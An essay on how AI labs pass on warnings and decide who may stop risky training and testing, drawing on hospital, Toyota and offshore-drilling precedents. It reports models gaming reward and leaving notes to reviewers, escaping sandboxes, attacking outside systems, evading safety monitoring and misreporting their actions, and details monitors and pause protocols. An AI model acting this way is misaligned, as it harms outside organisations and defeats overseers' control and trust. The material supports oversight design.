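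In July 2004, officials in Louisiana spent five days rehearsing their response to a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. They identified many of the problems that Hurricane Katrina caused thirteen months later, but had not finished turning those lessons into working plans when Katrina struck. An AI lab could make a similar mistake if it learned in a drill that its stop command fails, but left the repair until after the next release. Each fault found in a drill needs a named owner and a deadline. If the fault is as serious as a failed stop command, the lab should pause further risky tests until someone has fixed it and run the drill again.

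## Getting a warning to someone who can act

Under the severity table above, the engineer with the 2.10 a.m. alert has fifteen minutes to pass it on. A researcher who thinks the lab monitors its tests too loosely has no alarm to point to, and may need weeks to reach anyone who could change the monitoring. Either warning has to pass through several people, any of whom can lose it without meaning to.

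### How warnings get lost

Some warnings are never passed on because nobody recognises them. Anthropic did not find out that Claude had broken into three organisations until OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to investigate. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

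Human observers can miss warning signs too. In February, Anthropic staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in reinforcement learning, was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic took this as one sign that the model was learning to game its scoring, and went back to a version from three days earlier. But the notes looked more like a quirk than a warning, and a busy engineer could easily have overlooked them.

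A warning that someone recognises may still go to the wrong team. An alert about heavy traffic on a package server naturally goes to the people whose job is to keep servers running. They can get the server working again and close the ticket without anyone asking why a model was sending the traffic. Something like this may have happened to the warning at OpenAI in May.

Warnings also get milder as they move up the management chain. Suppose a researcher writes that a model keeps looking for ways out of its sandbox and found one last night. Her team lead reports a sandbox problem that is being fixed, and his director tells the vice-president that testing will resume on Friday. Nobody has lied, but the vice-president has heard no reason to stop anything.

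Sometimes nobody answers a warning. If an on-call engineer misses a page, the paging software can alert someone else. An email to an executive has no such backup, and if no reply comes, the sender can't tell whether the executive disagreed, forgot or never opened it.

### The flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

Anthropic has described a case in which correct warnings about RL environments reached the people meant to judge them but still failed. An RL environment consists of a task, the software it runs in and the rules for scoring it. A faulty environment may give a model full marks for cheating, or contain a task that the model can pass only by cheating.

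By spring 2026 Anthropic had automated tools checking all its environments before and during training, and a person had to judge each flag. But the company was building environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them.

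In August, Anthropic reported that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. It hasn't said how many flags this affected, when the reviewers dismissed them, or why.

Anthropic has some evidence that such flaws matter. Its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked internal and outside systems, and tried to get round safety monitoring in order to cheat. The same model before this training didn't misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The researchers concentrated the flaws on purpose, so the experiment can't show how much damage a few wrongly dismissed flags did. Anthropic says only that imperfect quality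 control "may have contributed" to its incidents.

Reviewers often have an understandable reason to dismiss flags, since most can be false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 runs a night, 10 of which are dangerous. It catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 100 runs. Only about one flag in twelve is real, so a reviewer who dismisses every flag unread is right more than 90% of the time. This excuse is weaker for Anthropic's environments, because the April freeze showed that faults were common.

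Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, and expects to work more with the environments' owners to make its monitoring more precise. Stricter criteria address the right problem, although the company hasn't published them. Involving the owners could help or hurt, because they know best whether odd behaviour is a fault but also have the most to lose if their environment is removed from training. A lab could let owners explain a flag but have someone else decide whether to dismiss it.

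Labs would also benefit from logging who dismissed each warning, when, and on what evidence, and having a second reviewer recheck a random sample of the dismissals. If reviewers dismissed 400 warnings in a quarter, and 2 of the 40 rechecked turned out to be correct, the lab should expect about 20 wrong dismissals in all. It can't estimate this by looking only at the warnings its reviewers upheld.

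Anthropic has built a monitor for evaluations that checks for attempts to escape and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action and ends the task before anyone reviews the case, and it alerts a person who can then judge what happened.

### Designing the route

A lab can have one channel for warnings or several. A single channel is easy to remember and makes patterns easier to see, but whoever runs it can block a warning. With several channels, people can report through another if one is blocked, but related warnings end up in different inboxes and each recipient may assume that someone else is handling the problem. It seems best to offer several channels and keep a single record of every warning.

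For urgent warnings, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests copying CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to carry critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In 1979, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could send it, using an automated system that delivered it to all recipients at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. According to a declassified CIA report, CRITIC cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour in its first year. Faster delivery doesn't guarantee a better decision. In an AI lab, sending a warning to all recipients at once would also prevent it from being softened as it is passed up, because the head of incident response would read the engineer's own words.

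Time limits keep a warning from stalling when someone doesn't answer. In the invented lab, the paging software might call a deputy if on-call security hasn't answered within five minutes, and the head of incident response after ten. Because the software escalates automatically, the engineer never has to decide whether to wake her boss's boss. If nobody answers at all, the default-to-pause rule still stops the run.

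The same idea works for less urgent concerns, with deadlines in days. A lab might promise to acknowledge a concern within two working days and answer it within ten. A concern still unanswered by then would automatically go to the next level. The answer should state what someone decided and why, so "We've passed this on" would not be enough.

Staff also need a way to raise warnings without going through their own manager, whose deadline may suffer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a process in which a three-person panel reviews technical disagreements. Ideally, the panel's members know the subject and sit outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal. *Safety Features* calls this a resolution mechanism because the panel has to settle the issue, whereas a reporting mechanism only makes leaders aware of it.

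The proposal would also let an employee stay anonymous by having a surrogate represent them, because fear of retaliation has often kept people at government agencies from using such channels. Anonymity may be harder to preserve in an AI lab, where perhaps six people know enough about a training run to have written the complaint.

### Why people stay silent

The best-known research on speaking up began with *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School. It examined medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. Over six months, investigators reviewed patients' charts and collected reports from staff. Staff also completed a survey about their unit's leadership and working relationships.

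Edmondson expected better hospital teams to make fewer drug errors, but they had more recorded errors, and the rates differed roughly tenfold between units. An observer who didn't know the rates visited the units and found that people discussed mistakes openly in some and feared blame in others. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably reporting more of their errors, not making more. An AI lab should therefore be suspicious of a team that never raises a warning. If the lab rewards teams for low incident counts, they will report fewer of the incidents that occur.

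Amy Edmondson's 1999 paper, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company. More than 400 team members answered questions such as whether their team held mistakes against people. Managers and others who depended on the teams' work rated the teams' performance. Teams with more psychological safety asked for help and discussed errors more, and teams that did these things performed better.

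James Detert and Edmondson looked at the beliefs behind silence in *Implicit Voice Theories*, published in 2011. They drew on interviews at a large multinational company and then on surveys of other workers. Many people followed unspoken rules:

- Don't criticise something the boss may have helped to create.
- Don't speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
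- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly reported staying silent more. The belief that a concern needs solid data is a particular problem for an AI lab, because early warnings rarely come with any. The belief that employees shouldn't go over their boss's head could keep them from using a good escalation route, which is another reason to have warnings move up automatically.

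None of this research shows that psychological safety causes better results. Eight hospital units is a very small sample, and investigators could count only detected errors, so the true error rates are unknown. At the manufacturer, success may have made teams feel safe, or good managers may have produced both the success and the sense of safety. The surveys on silence relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour. Findings from hospital units and factory teams also may not apply to AI labs.

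Silence also can't explain every lost warning, since the two OpenAI employees in the New York Times story say they did speak up.

### Protected channels

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

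The signatories asked for an end to such agreements where they cover concerns about risk, and for a verifiably anonymous way to reach boards and regulators (The Financial Gazette, *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*). They also wanted protection for people who go public after exhausting internal routes. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

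OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff and contractors report a safety concern to the compliance team at any time, anonymously if they wish, and go to a regulator without telling the company. AIWI, a group that campaigns on AI whistleblowing, rates it the most comprehensive such policy among frontier developers in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

But OpenAI's policy is weaker on safety concerns than on misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for safety concerns and promises only to tell the employee when the review has ended. Whether a report has a response deadline therefore depends on how it is classified, which isn't always obvious. Intentional violations of OpenAI's safety policies count as misconduct, but failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework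 is listed as a safety concern.

When reviewing a safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. It can also conclude that the appropriate people have already dealt with the concern, in which case an employee who thinks they decided badly may get no further. OpenAI argues that resolving such concerns can be "a high context endeavor" and is often best done through ordinary discussion. That is fair for many disagreements about a launch, but ordinary discussion offers little to an employee whose executives have read the warning and rejected it.

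Anthropic's published channel is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the company's frontier safety policy, and AIWI notes that other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic hadn't made public. Staff can report anonymously through an outside platform. Anthropic added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach in an update it issued internally in February 2026 and published in March. The informal route should help people who feel they need proof before speaking. But staff have no obvious way to use these channels to report a worry about something the safety policy allows, and whenever Anthropic loosens that policy, there is less they can report as a breach.

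AIWI, a campaign group, claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. Any lab could check this with a short anonymous survey.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with power to act. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a safety team should qualify, but a colleague in another department who discovers the same problem may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

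SB 53 protects employees who disclose a catastrophic danger, and also those who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of SB 53 itself. Sayidali and colleagues object that the law protects safety disclosures only when the danger is catastrophic, which is a high bar for someone with an early suspicion, but an employee who reports a violation doesn't have to show a catastrophic danger.

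Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, and send employees who use it monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report. In most cases, the developers must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Some OpenAI employees therefore have a right to monthly updates that the company's own section on safety concerns doesn't mention.

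The United States still has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the main proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), a worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

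Another federal measure could weaken state protection. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Business Standard, 2026), a Reuters report, describes Senate talks on a wider AI bill, part of which would stop states from enforcing laws on certain AI risks. It is unclear whether that would affect SB 53's whistleblower rules.

People who want stronger protection disagree about the phrase "substantial and specific". Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts haven't taken it to require a catastrophe. *Safety Features* warns that an employee may struggle to prove a specific danger because AI risks are so uncertain. It raises the option of protecting anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This "reasonable belief" standard fits early warnings better, because they rarely point to one specific danger.

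Even a generous whistleblower law works slowly and mostly after the retaliation has happened, and retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and gave as its reason an allegation that she denies. Her former colleagues can't easily tell who is right, and some may keep quiet about their own concerns either way.

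### The case against telling more people

Sending every flag to several people creates noise. If the hypothetical monitor's 109 nightly flags each went to four people, they would receive 436 messages in total to learn of nine dangerous runs. The usual solution is to have one reviewer clear the easy cases first. This is reasonable, but the reviewer could make the same mistake as Anthropic's reviewers, so the lab has to recheck some of the cases the reviewer dismissed.

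Leaks are a more serious worry. A report of an escape may describe an unfixed software flaw that an outsider could exploit. A lab can limit this risk by letting anyone raise a warning but sending the details only to a short list of roles chosen in advance. OpenAI shares what people report under its policy only with those who have a strict need to know. However, leaders can't act on a warning if nobody thought they needed to know about it. Good internal routes may also prevent some leaks, because an employee who gets a proper answer has less reason to call a journalist.

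Escalation also takes time away from other work, and if every odd transcript leads to a meeting, researchers may stop mentioning them. *Safety Features* recommends setting the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for pausing work. Most reports would then take someone a few minutes to read. This works only if the lab keeps the two thresholds separate. If staff learn that every escalation ends in a pause, the engineer at 2.10 will again weigh losing a night of computing against a hunch before she tells anyone.

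## Deciding who may stop work and who may overrule them

By 2.25 a.m. the engineer's warning that a model may have escaped its sandbox has reached on-call security, a researcher on model behaviour and the head of incident response. If the lab hasn't already decided which of them may stop the test, they will have to work it out on the phone, perhaps while the test's owner asks for one more hour.

A lab can give stop authority to anyone from its newest employee to its board, and a government can also claim it. The table compares seven arrangements. Its entries are rough judgements about a typical lab, and the speeds assume that whoever holds the authority is willing to use it.

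| Who may stop work | Speed | Information | Independence from commercial goals | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worker | Seconds to minutes | Close view of one task, little of the wider picture | Weak if their own team's deadline suffers | Their manager, unless the rules forbid it |
| On-call team | Minutes, day or night | Alerts and logs, but perhaps not why the model acted | Moderate; depends on who manages the team | Head of incident response, executives |
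| Named officer | Hours | Reports from several teams, and the standing to ask for more | Depends on who can dismiss the officer | Chief executive, or the board if the officer answers to it |
| Committee | Days, or hours with an emergency procedure | Written evidence from several specialisms | Depends on who sits on it | Usually the chief executive |
| Chief executive | Minutes once told, which may take days | Summaries | Low; answers for revenue and launches | Board |
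| Board | Days to weeks | Mostly what executives present | Higher if directors have no financial stake | Whoever elects the directors |
| Government | Weeks to months, faster with emergency powers | Company reports, unless inspectors work inside the lab | High towards the company, lower towards national economic goals | Courts, legislature |

People who are more independent of the work usually act more slowly and know less about its details. An engineer can end a test in a minute, but she then has to keep working with the people whose test she ended. Directors don't have that worry, but the model may have done its damage before they can meet. A board can also have less power than it appears to. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back as chief executive within five days.

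A lab that decides who may stop a run can easily forget to decide who may cancel the stop. If the test's owner can restart a run that an engineer has stopped, the engineer only has the right to interrupt it. Car factories and offshore oil platforms have both faced this problem and solved it differently.

### The andon cord and the offshore rule

*Andon* is a Japanese word for a lantern. At Toyota it refers to the lit board above an assembly line that shows where a problem has occurred. Jeffrey Liker describes the system in *The Toyota Way* (2004):

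1. A worker who notices a defect, or can't finish a task in time, pulls a cord or presses a button.
2. The board lights up yellow for that workstation, and the line keeps moving.
3. The team leader comes over. On a line that builds a car a minute, the leader has perhaps 15 to 30 seconds before the car enters the next workstation.
4. If the leader fixes the problem, or sees that workers can fix it while the car moves on, the leader cancels the call.
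5. Otherwise the light turns red and that section of the line stops automatically.

A Toyota worker who pulls the cord is asking for help. The line stops only if the problem isn't fixed in time, and it then stops automatically. The team leader can overrule the worker, but has to come and look first. Toyota keeps a few cars in reserve between sections, so when one section stops, the next can keep working for several minutes.

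The US rule on offshore stop-work authority came after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which eleven workers died. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore drilling, added it to its safety rules in 2013:

1. Anyone on the facility may stop work, or refuse a task, if they see an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The operator must give everyone this authority "without fear of reprisal".
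2. People who are told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops safely.
3. Work resumes only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger never existed or has passed.
4. The operator must put that decision in writing as soon as practicable.

The operator has to choose the holder of ultimate work authority in advance and make sure that everyone on board knows who it is.

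So an offshore supervisor can't refuse a stop before it happens. A supervisor who disagrees has to wait for the decision to resume, which one named person makes on the record. This protects offshore workers more strongly than factory workers, but an offshore worker must believe that the danger is imminent. The engineer at 2.10 couldn't have said that, and the OpenAI staff who found the message board on June 27 probably couldn't have either. The andon cord suits uncertain cases better, because a worker can pull it without being sure there is a problem.

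The cord's short delay is safe in a factory because a badly fitted door does no harm in 30 seconds. A model that can escape its sandbox may do a lot of harm before a responder can act. An AI lab could therefore use both rules. Anyone could raise an alert they were unsure about, which would lead to a pause unless a responder cleared it, and anyone could stop a run outright once a model had crossed a security boundary. Both rules depend on people being willing to use them, and neither industry can assume that they will be.

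### When a stop is worth its cost

How freely a lab should hand out the right to stop depends on what a needless stop costs compared with a missed one. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, C the cost of stopping, and H the harm that stopping would avoid. Stopping costs C whether or not the alert is real. Carrying on costs nothing if the alert is false and H if it is real, which averages out at p × H. Stopping is therefore the better choice when p × H is greater than C, which is the same as:

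p > C / H

If we again assume that 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, p is about 8% for the hypothetical monitor described earlier, which catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

Suppose a stop costs $1 million in lost computing and delay, and a dangerous run would do $200 million of harm if nobody stopped it. The threshold for stopping, C/H, is then 0.5%. The 8% chance that an alert is real is well above this, so the lab should stop, even though about 11 of every 12 alerts are false.

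A lab with 1,000 such runs a year would get about 11 alerts. Stopping for all of them would cost $11 million and avoid $180 million of harm on average. But in about four years out of ten, every alert would be false, and the stops would cost about $10 million and prevent no harm. The people who insisted on stopping will find that hard to defend in a budget meeting unless the lab has agreed on the calculation beforehand.

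Someone who bears much of the cost of a stop but little of the harm it could prevent will decide differently. Suppose a stop costs the test's owner $500,000 in his team's budget and schedule, which is half the total cost, while his share of the harm would be $2 million, only 1% of the total. He would then stop the run only if the chance of harm were above 25%. At 8% he lets it continue, and on his own figures he is right to. If the lab gave teams back most of the computing time they lose to safety stops, so that a stop cost him only $20,000, his threshold would fall to 1% and he would stop the run.

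A whole company can be in the same position, because when a model breaks into another firm's servers, that firm suffers most of the damage. A lab that expects to pay for 5% of the harm counts H as $10 million, which gives it a threshold of 10%, so it also carries on. Moving the decision from the test's owner to a safety team doesn't solve this if the team is expected to protect only the company. Legal liability might solve it by making the company pay for more of the harm.

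Repeated false alarms don't by themselves weaken the case for stopping. If the monitor and the runs haven't changed, the twelfth alert is as likely to be real as the first, even after eleven false alarms. With these figures, any eleven consecutive alerts have a 39% chance of all being false. A much longer series is evidence that the estimate of p is wrong. If p were really 8%, fifty consecutive false alarms would happen only about 1% of the time, so by then the lab should recalculate p instead of urging staff to stay alert.

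If the monitor flagged 20% of harmless runs instead of 1%, p would be about 0.45%, just below the threshold. Stopping for every alert would then no longer be justified, and the lab would need a second check before each stop. The formula also leaves out the effect of false alarms on responders, who may tire and start to clear real alerts. Under these assumptions, clearing one real alert by mistake does as much damage as 200 needless stops.

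The hardest values to estimate in this calculation are p and H. No lab has much data on how often a new model will escape from a new sandbox, and the possible harm ranges from nothing to a catastrophe that no sum of money represents well. In this example, stopping would still be the better choice if H were ten times smaller. But if H were above $1 billion, the threshold would fall below 0.1%, which is the risk of every run before the monitor has flagged anything. In that case, the lab should not have started the run without better safeguards.

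Wrongly cancelling a stop can do far more harm than stopping needlessly, so it makes sense to let many people stop a run but only a few cancel the stop. The labs' published policies mostly deal with a different kind of decision.

### Who decides at each lab

An oversight body may have the power to advise, to block a release, or to halt training or testing. Executives can ignore a body that can only advise. A body that can block a release must agree before customers get the model, but the company can keep running the model internally until then. The power to halt training or testing was the one that mattered in July 2026, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

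Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, leaves most decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The company's experts assess catastrophic risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The two officials then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the plans for development or deployment that follow from it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect part of its board.

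The board and the Trust can block a decision in one situation. A lab may argue that its risky model adds little danger because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both bodies must approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a lower threshold, in which the decision need only be "partly based" on such an argument. The chief executive and the officer are the obvious people to judge whether the role was major, but they would also decide alone if it was not.

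The Trust can also call for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, but it can't stop a run. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing, and may choose to pause in others. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer, and the officer's listed duties don't include stopping a run that goes wrong overnight.

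OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of staff, recommends what to do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision on a launch and can accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review such decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model while its remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. This promise is weaker than it seems because the leadership decides what is acceptable unless the board steps in.

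Since July, OpenAI has added earlier checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages (research in sandboxes, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group may not see all of them.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes acted without users' permission and wasn't always honest about what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the BBC that it "didn't quite meet the bar". This is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a finished product, but weaker evidence about who has the power to do so, since Jain could have given the same explanation whether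 she made the decision or only advised on it.

OpenAI has also paused training, halting reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its framework had committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level of risk, and by August it had preliminary evidence that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development because of safety concerns.

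Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company draws up a response plan when tests suggest that a model is close to a dangerous capability. Bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council then approve the plan. Outsiders can't tell from this wording which council has the final say. General release also requires an approved safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large internal deployments. If it can't find adequate safeguards, it may put development on hold, but it hasn't promised to.

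Meta and xAI have published less detail. In its 2025 framework, Meta leaves the decision to senior decision-makers, who take advice from internal and outside experts. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the framework's critical level of risk and the company can't reduce that risk. In August 2025, xAI said it intended to make a named "risk owner" responsible for each major area of risk. It also said it would temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running made a catastrophe materially more likely, but it didn't specify who would give the order.

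At all five companies, executives or committees of insiders have most of the power over releases and training, and outside directors mostly review their decisions. This can work when a decision can wait for a report, but the engineer at 2.10 needs a rule that is already in place.

### OpenAI's default-to-pause rule

OpenAI published such a rule on August 18, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It works in four steps:

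1. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its use of tools.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up the activity.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
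4. If those teams can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The two half-hours can add up, so a model might run for an hour after the system first detects something. OpenAI has responded faster at least once. In September a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

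OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On August 7, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The rule on pausing covers only the highest-priority alerts, so whether work pauses depends heavily on how the monitoring system grades what it finds. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches, though this varies a lot between workloads. The company pays this even when nothing goes wrong, which may give competitors a reason to skip monitoring.

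The rule would have made a clear difference on July 19, when responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. It would have required them to pause the tests within half an hour unless they could show that the alert was false. Its effect on June 27 is less certain, because the monitoring system would first have had to recognise scanning during a hacking test as a likely violation of a critical boundary.

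The stopping formula suggests that the standard should be as demanding as the word "conclusively" implies. With the figures used earlier, a responder should let a run continue only if they are more than 99.5% sure that the alert is false, so a plausible innocent explanation isn't enough.

OpenAI doesn't say what happens if the three teams disagree. Researchers belong in the group because they know what the run was supposed to do, but they are also the people most likely to want it to finish. A missed alert is much worse than a needless pause, so it would be safer to let any one team pause the run but require all three to agree before clearing the alert.

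When a worker pulls the andon cord, Toyota's line stops automatically unless the team leader intervenes. At OpenAI, by contrast, teams have to act to stop the work, and they may be asleep or arguing. OpenAI has promised a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, which would solve part of this problem.

The model also keeps running while the teams investigate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 recorded actions in four or five days, or roughly 80 every half hour. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would often be better. If suspending a run for half an hour costs $20,000 instead of $1 million, the threshold in the example drops from 0.5% to 0.01%, and almost any serious alert would justify a pause. But pausing a very large training run leaves thousands of chips idle, which may be expensive.

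OpenAI has since moved in this direction. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian-language report from November, the model that monitors each frontier training run can now order a stop itself, and the run halts within 35 seconds of the decision. This gives stop authority to software, which faces no career pressure to keep a run going. The lab still has to decide which people may overrule it. If the run's owner can restart the run with one command, doing so will soon become a habit.

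### Letting governments block a model

None of these arrangements binds a company whose leaders have decided to go ahead. Amodei writes in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no reason to think he would find this out and then stop.

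Several people have proposed giving the power to a government instead. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing, outside assessments and government powers to restrict dangerous deployments, Business Standard reports. In August, members of the US Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu of California. Florida's attorney general has asked for a preliminary injunction in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, and his demands include a ban on developing new models without additional safeguards, The Korea Times reports.

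Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that is on the market, so an unreleased research model may not be covered. California's SB 53 relies on publication, reporting and fines, and gives no official the power to hold a model back.

The best argument for such a power is that much of the harm falls on outsiders. In the earlier example, a lab that expected to pay for 5% of the damage carried on at sixteen times the risk at which it should have stopped. A regulator with no share in the revenue could count all of the harm. A rule that applied to every lab would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. OpenAI said its September pause put it at such a disadvantage, and in November both it and Anthropic asked for common rules for this reason.

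One objection is that a government would be too slow and know too little. No ministry can answer a page at 2.10 a.m., so an official's power to block could only supplement the lab's own on-call team. That power suits decisions that come with some notice, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Even then, officials would have to rely largely on evidence from the company. To address this, Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside the labs with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz supports the idea but reports that the labs haven't given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

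The standard officials would apply is also unclear. Business Standard points out that there is no agreed measure of when a model is too capable to deploy, or agreed test of whether a model can safely help train its successor. Without them, a decision to block a model is hard to justify or challenge. Mowshowitz worries instead that every company could pass because it has learned to write the required report. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it.

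A third worry is foreign competition. Amodei calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. This is a serious argument against stopping a whole country's labs for years, but a much weaker one against holding back one model for six weeks while its developer repairs a sandbox.

Finally, officials could abuse the power. They might favour a company with better connections, demand changes unrelated to safety, or approve a dangerous model because the country wants to stay ahead. Requiring written reasons, a fixed time limit and a quick appeal to a court would help against improper blocks, but not much against improper approvals. When officials improperly approve a model, it matters whether another authority, such as a state, can still act. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can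 exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees for the most advanced models.

A power to block releases is easier to design than a power to halt training, because a release happens at a definite moment and the developer has already tested the model by then. But a power to block releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. A government could cover training without supervising every run by setting conditions that a lab must meet before it trains a model with access to tools, such as working monitoring, a tested stop command and a named person who can use it at night. It could then suspend such training at any lab that fails an inspection.

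## Choosing what to stop and how far

Once the engineer who received the 2.10 a.m. alert decides to stop, she has to choose what to stop. She could end the one run that made the outside connection, or cut the network for every run in the same environment. The head of incident response could go further and lock the model's weights so that nobody can run it.

### From one run to all training

The table lists the main options roughly in order of reach. Its entries are judgements about a typical lab. The last column covers only lifting the stop, because no stop reverses harm that a model has already done.

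| Stop | Protects against | Costs | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one run | That copy's next action | Hours of computing, and perhaps evidence in the machine's memory | Minutes, though some work is lost |
| Block a tool or network | Harm by that route, from every run that uses it | Legitimate work that needs the route | Minutes |
| Restrict some users | Misuse by those people | Lost service, including for people shut out by mistake | Minutes to days |
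| Return to an earlier version | Behaviour the model has picked up since | Improvements made since | Easy if the lab kept the newer version |
| Withdraw a model | Harm through customers' use | Revenue and disruption to customers | Days, but some customers may have left |
| Lock the weights | Any use of the model, and some kinds of theft | Research on the model, including into what went wrong | Hours to days; impossible if the lab deletes them |
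| Halt a family of models | The same fault in related models | Several teams' work, and a search for every copy | Model by model, after checks |
| Halt all training | Faults the lab can't yet locate | Idle chips, late models and lost ground to competitors | Slow, because each run needs clearing |

A wider stop doesn't always protect against more. Withdrawing a model from customers, for example, does nothing about the copies running inside the lab.

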